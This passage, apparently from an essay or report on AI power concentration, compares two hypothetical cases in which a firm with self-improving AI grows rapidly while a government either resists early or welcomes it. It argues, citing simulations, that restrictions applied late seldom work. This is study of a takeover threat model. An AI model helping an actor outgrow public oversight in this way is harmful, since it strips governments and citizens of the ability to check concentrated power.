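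In the second case, the same orders appear on the same date, but the government welcomes them because it wants the jobs and the weapons and fears falling behind China. It speeds up the firm's permits and buys much of what the plants produce. It begins to worry only in mid-2037, when the firm has half as much capital as the rest of the country. A court case or a new law would then take until at least 2041. A government order under existing powers could take effect by early 2038, but only if the government could manage without the firm's goods and AI while enforcing it. In Sytsma's simulations, even strong restrictions seldom worked that late against a leader whose AI improved itself.

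The firm grows equally fast in both cases. The only difference in assumptions is whether the government treats this growth as a possible threat while the firm is still small. A doubling time of weeks would leave a government short of time whatever its attitude, but nobody has a production method that fast.
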